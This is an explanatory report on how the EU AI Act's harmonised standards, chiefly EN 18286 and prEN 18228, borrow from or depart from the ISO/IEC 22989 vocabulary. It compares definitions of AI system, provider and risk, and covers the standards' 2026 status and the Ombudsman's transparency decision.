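It is less clear whether ISO/IEC 23053 is free. The task force's proposed criteria include descriptions of frameworks that guide the development of standards, so it might qualify, but a standard also needs approval. The OECD's catalogue entry gives no price and refers readers to the publisher. The free vocabulary alone may not contain every definition that users of ISO/IEC 5338 and 42005 need, because both standards also adopt the framework's definitions.

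## How the EU AI Act standards use the vocabulary

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank emergency patients by urgency, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards from the committee JTC 21. The committee's drafts copy a few definitions from the vocabulary but take the legally important ones from the Act, and they show no sign of using the machine learning framework. The committee could have built on both documents, which had been European Standards for about a year when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

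### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European Standard that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI adopts at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. If the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the product does not comply.

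A European Standard may therefore have nothing to do with the Act, and a standard written for the Act has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it. EN ISO/IEC 22989 is only a European Standard. SC 42 wrote it before the Commission first requested AI standards in 2023. CEN and CENELEC can still answer a request by adopting an existing international standard, but the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, and terminology is not one of them.

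Following the vocabulary or the framework gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Estonian standards catalogue links EN 18286, JTC 21's quality management standard, to the Act, but links the vocabulary to no EU law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first standard to support the Act, although CEN had approved the vocabulary and the framework three years earlier.

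The Commission checks each finished standard against its request and the law before citing it. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after citation, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawing the citation also ends the presumption of conformity.

Companies don't have to use harmonised standards. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, allows them to rely on other standards or on their own technical solutions. A company that does this can still cite the vocabulary in its technical documentation, but it must itself justify its choice and produce evidence that it meets each requirement.

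### Two definitions of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD's 2023 definition. The Act's definition differs from the ISO and IEC definition in several ways.

| Element | ISO/IEC 22989 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Engineered | Machine-based |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Varying levels |
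| Adapting after deployment | Not mentioned | Possible, not required |
| Inference | Not mentioned | Must infer from its input how to generate outputs |
| Examples of outputs | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| Effect of outputs | Not mentioned | Can influence physical or virtual environments |

The outputs differ least, because both lists are only examples. The Act is broader on objectives, since it includes ones that nobody wrote down.

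"Autonomy" is the easiest word to misread, because the Act and ISO/IEC 22989 use it differently. In ISO/IEC 22989, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use. Recital 12 of the Act explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, which is much closer to what ISO/IEC 22989 calls automation. Hardly any product on the market meets the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, so the Act would regulate almost nothing if it used "autonomy" in that sense.

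The accountant's tax spreadsheet is an AI system under the ISO and IEC definition, but it doesn't meet the AI Act's requirement for inference. The spreadsheet runs on a machine and produces an output for an objective. It recalculates without help when someone enters a salary, which may be enough autonomy. It doesn't adapt, but the Act doesn't require adaptation. But the accountant has already specified how to turn a salary into a tax bill, so the spreadsheet doesn't infer how to generate its output.

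Recital 12 supports this reading, because it excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined only by people. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude basic data processing, and give ordinary spreadsheet software without AI features as an example. The spreadsheet is therefore not an AI system under the Act.

The boundary is less clear for other software. Recital 12 includes systems that infer from knowledge people have encoded, so an expert system that combines hundreds of tax rules can fall under the Act, but no particular number of rules separates a spreadsheet from an expert system. The guidelines also exclude some uses of well-established methods such as linear regression, on the grounds that these methods can infer but do no more than basic data processing. The taxi fare model, y = 3 + 7x, might therefore fall outside the Act,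 although the vocabulary uses the same equation to illustrate machine learning. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

### Providers and deployers

Suppose firm A trains a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, firm B sells it under its own name, and hospital C uses it.

| Party | Role in ISO/IEC 22989 | Role under the Act |
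|---|---|---|
| Firm A | AI producer | Supplier to the provider |
| Firm B | AI provider | Provider |
| Hospital C | AI customer | Deployer |

Firm B is an AI provider under the vocabulary because it supplies the system to others. It is also a provider under the Act, which defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. If firm B resold the system under firm A's name, firm A would be the provider under the Act and firm B only a distributor, but firm B would still be an AI provider under the vocabulary.

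The difference matters because most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, including the duty to have a quality management system. If a contract makes "the AI provider" responsible for legal compliance and defines the term as the vocabulary does, a reseller that signs it could take on work that the Act assigns to the developer. The developer would still have to fulfil its duties to the authorities.

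An organisation can also have more than one role under the Act. If hospital C builds the system for its own use, it is both provider and deployer. If firm A's model is general-purpose and firm A places it on the market itself, firm A is the provider of the model and firm B is the provider of the system built on it. Someone who uses an AI system for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, but would be a user under the vocabulary.

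The patients are "AI subjects" under the vocabulary because the system affects them. JTC 21's draft standards call them "affected persons". The risk management draft uses "subject" for someone who takes part in a real-world test of a system, so a patient could be an AI subject under the vocabulary without being a subject under that draft.

### Definitions in the draft standards

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has no normative references, so the vocabulary as a whole does not apply to it. Instead, the draft copies individual definitions and gives their sources in notes. It takes "AI system", "provider" and "deployer" from the Act, with small wording changes. Five of the eight entries in clause 3.3, which covers terms relating to AI systems, come from ISO/IEC 22989: inference, machine learning algorithm, machine learning model, prediction and training.

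Only those five of the draft's 55 definitions come from the vocabulary, and all five describe how machine learning works. The draft uses none of the vocabulary's definitions of roles or trustworthiness. Because the draft copies the text of the definitions, a later amendment to the vocabulary would not change EN 18286 unless JTC 21 revised that standard too.

Definitions copied from two sources sometimes fit together awkwardly. The Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions and content as separate outputs, but under the vocabulary's definition of "prediction", a synthetic image is a prediction. If the vocabulary's broad definition of "inference" also governed the word "infers" in the Act's definition, the tax spreadsheet would again count as an AI system. The draft doesn't link those two terms, although it does link "machine learning model" to the entry for inference. A court would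 presumably interpret "infers" by reading the Act.

"Training" causes a smaller problem. The draft defines it as determining or improving a model's parameters, then requires staff to be competent through "education, training or experience". The meaning is clear, but the draft does not use even the copied terms consistently. It is more careful with "validation", where a note states that the procedure is not directly related to the validation datasets used in machine learning.

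The vocabulary also influences parts of the draft that don't cite it as a source. The draft has headings for inception, design and development, for verification and validation, and for deployment, operation and monitoring, which are all stages in the vocabulary's life cycle. It takes its definition of "life cycle" from an engineering standard but changes "conception" to the vocabulary's word, "inception". An annex also uses the vocabulary's term "AI subjects" without defining it.

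The published text of EN 18286 differs from this draft. For example, the draft's scope included improving a quality management system. The scope in CEN's catalogue entry, *EN 18286* (2026), omits improvement and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk systems. Clause 3.3 also appears to differ in the published version, so the count of five out of eight applies only to the draft.

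The risk management standard, prEN 18228, relies even less on the vocabulary. The first 33 definitions in its May enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), include 13 from the Act and none from ISO/IEC 22989. Most of the others come from standards on quality, software testing and product safety. Later entries, including "harm" and "risk", could still draw on the vocabulary, but the draft's only normative reference is to another JTC 21 standard.

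The two documents also use "risk" differently. The vocabulary uses the broad sense of ISO 31000, the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The introduction to prEN 18228 gives risk two components, the probability of harm and its severity, and the draft covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The chance that firm B loses its biggest customer to a cheaper rival is a risk under the vocabulary but not under prEN 18228, which excludes risks to the organisation itself. The chance that the system ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint is a risk under both, if firm B's objectives include patient safety.

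Neither draft appears to use ISO/IEC 23053. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 does not list it in its bibliography, and prEN 18228 does not list it in its normative references. The framework would be more useful in a standard about training data, such as prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets, than in one about company procedures.

JTC 21 has also planned a technical report, TR 18347, on terms and architecture. It could explain how the Act's terms relate to those in the vocabulary. But technical reports contain no requirements, so this one would not create a presumption of conformity or override the definitions in the standards.

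### Why JTC 21 wrote new standards

The European Commission prefers European Standards to build on international ones where possible, and CEN's agreement with ISO lets CEN adopt an international text in full. For quality management, however, the Commission asked for a new standard. It found that the obvious candidate, the international standard on AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001), matches neither the goals nor the definitions of the quality management system that the Act requires.

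In the hospital example, firm B could choose under ISO/IEC 42001 to cut waiting times by a fifth and organise its work around that objective. Meeting that objective would not show that firm B had reported serious incidents to the authorities, as the Act requires. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 therefore defines quality in terms of regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which also considers what customers expect.

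ISO/IEC 42001 takes its definition of "AI system" from ISO/IEC 22989. A company using it could therefore include a tax spreadsheet that the Act does not regulate or, on a narrow reading of "human-defined objectives", leave out a language model that the Act covers. A harmonised standard has to apply to the same systems as the law it supports, or companies can't tell when the presumption of conformity applies to them.

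JTC 21 still reused parts of ISO/IEC 42001. Notes in the draft mark clauses on management responsibility, quality policy and objectives as modified versions of that standard's text, and one passage on documenting failures to meet requirements is identical. An annex matches the two documents clause by clause and lists no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the regulatory compliance strategy.

JTC 21 is also adopting some international texts for the Act, including ISO/IEC 24970 on logging and ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating language processing systems. If these two cite the vocabulary as a normative reference, as SC 42's standards usually do, more of its definitions could enter the AI Act standards. JTC 21 would then have to make clear that the Act's definition of an AI system takes priority.

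### Status in December 2026

EN 18286 is the furthest along of the main standards. Its formal vote closed in June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July. They announced its publication on 30 July, and the Commission then cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

Sources give two dates for the citation, which probably refer to different events. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date the standard took effect, after the decision appeared in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* gives 19 October as the date the Commission announced the citation. The presumption of conformity depends on publication, so 14 October is the better date to use.

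| Standard | Subject | Articles of the Act | Latest documented stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Mainly 17 | Cited, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft, mid-2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12–14 | Unpublished in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In preparation, October 2025 |
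| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In preparation, October 2025 |

The citation of EN 18286 helps firm B only with its organisation. The draft's annex matching its clauses to the Act mostly covers the list of procedures in Article 17, along with monitoring after sale and part of the duty to keep technical documentation. Following the standard does not give a firm a presumption that its system ranks patients accurately. That would require a cited standard on accuracy, and none appears to exist yet.

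The European Parliament and Council gave companies and standards bodies more time on 8 July by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act's timetable. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For high-risk AI built into certain products that have their own EU safety rules, the date is August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

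### The Ombudsman's request for transparency

Outsiders can't easily find out who proposed the definitions in a finished standard or why the committee chose them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who draft AI standards, and the committee's minutes and working documents to be made public. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the work.

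The group's main legal argument was that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice ruled in 2016, so they should be drafted as openly as other EU law. The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus, and that its own task is to check the results. It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But when the campaigners asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it had no documents showing them.

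In her decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she considers that the Commission reviews the substance of standards properly and is working to involve more civil society groups. But she suggested ways for it to encourage more transparency in the standards bodies, and her office publicised these suggestions on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

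The Commission does not have to follow these suggestions. If JTC 21 did publish its minutes and working documents, they might show why the committee took five machine learning terms from the vocabulary but left out the definitions of robustness, transparency and bias, all subjects that the Act regulates.
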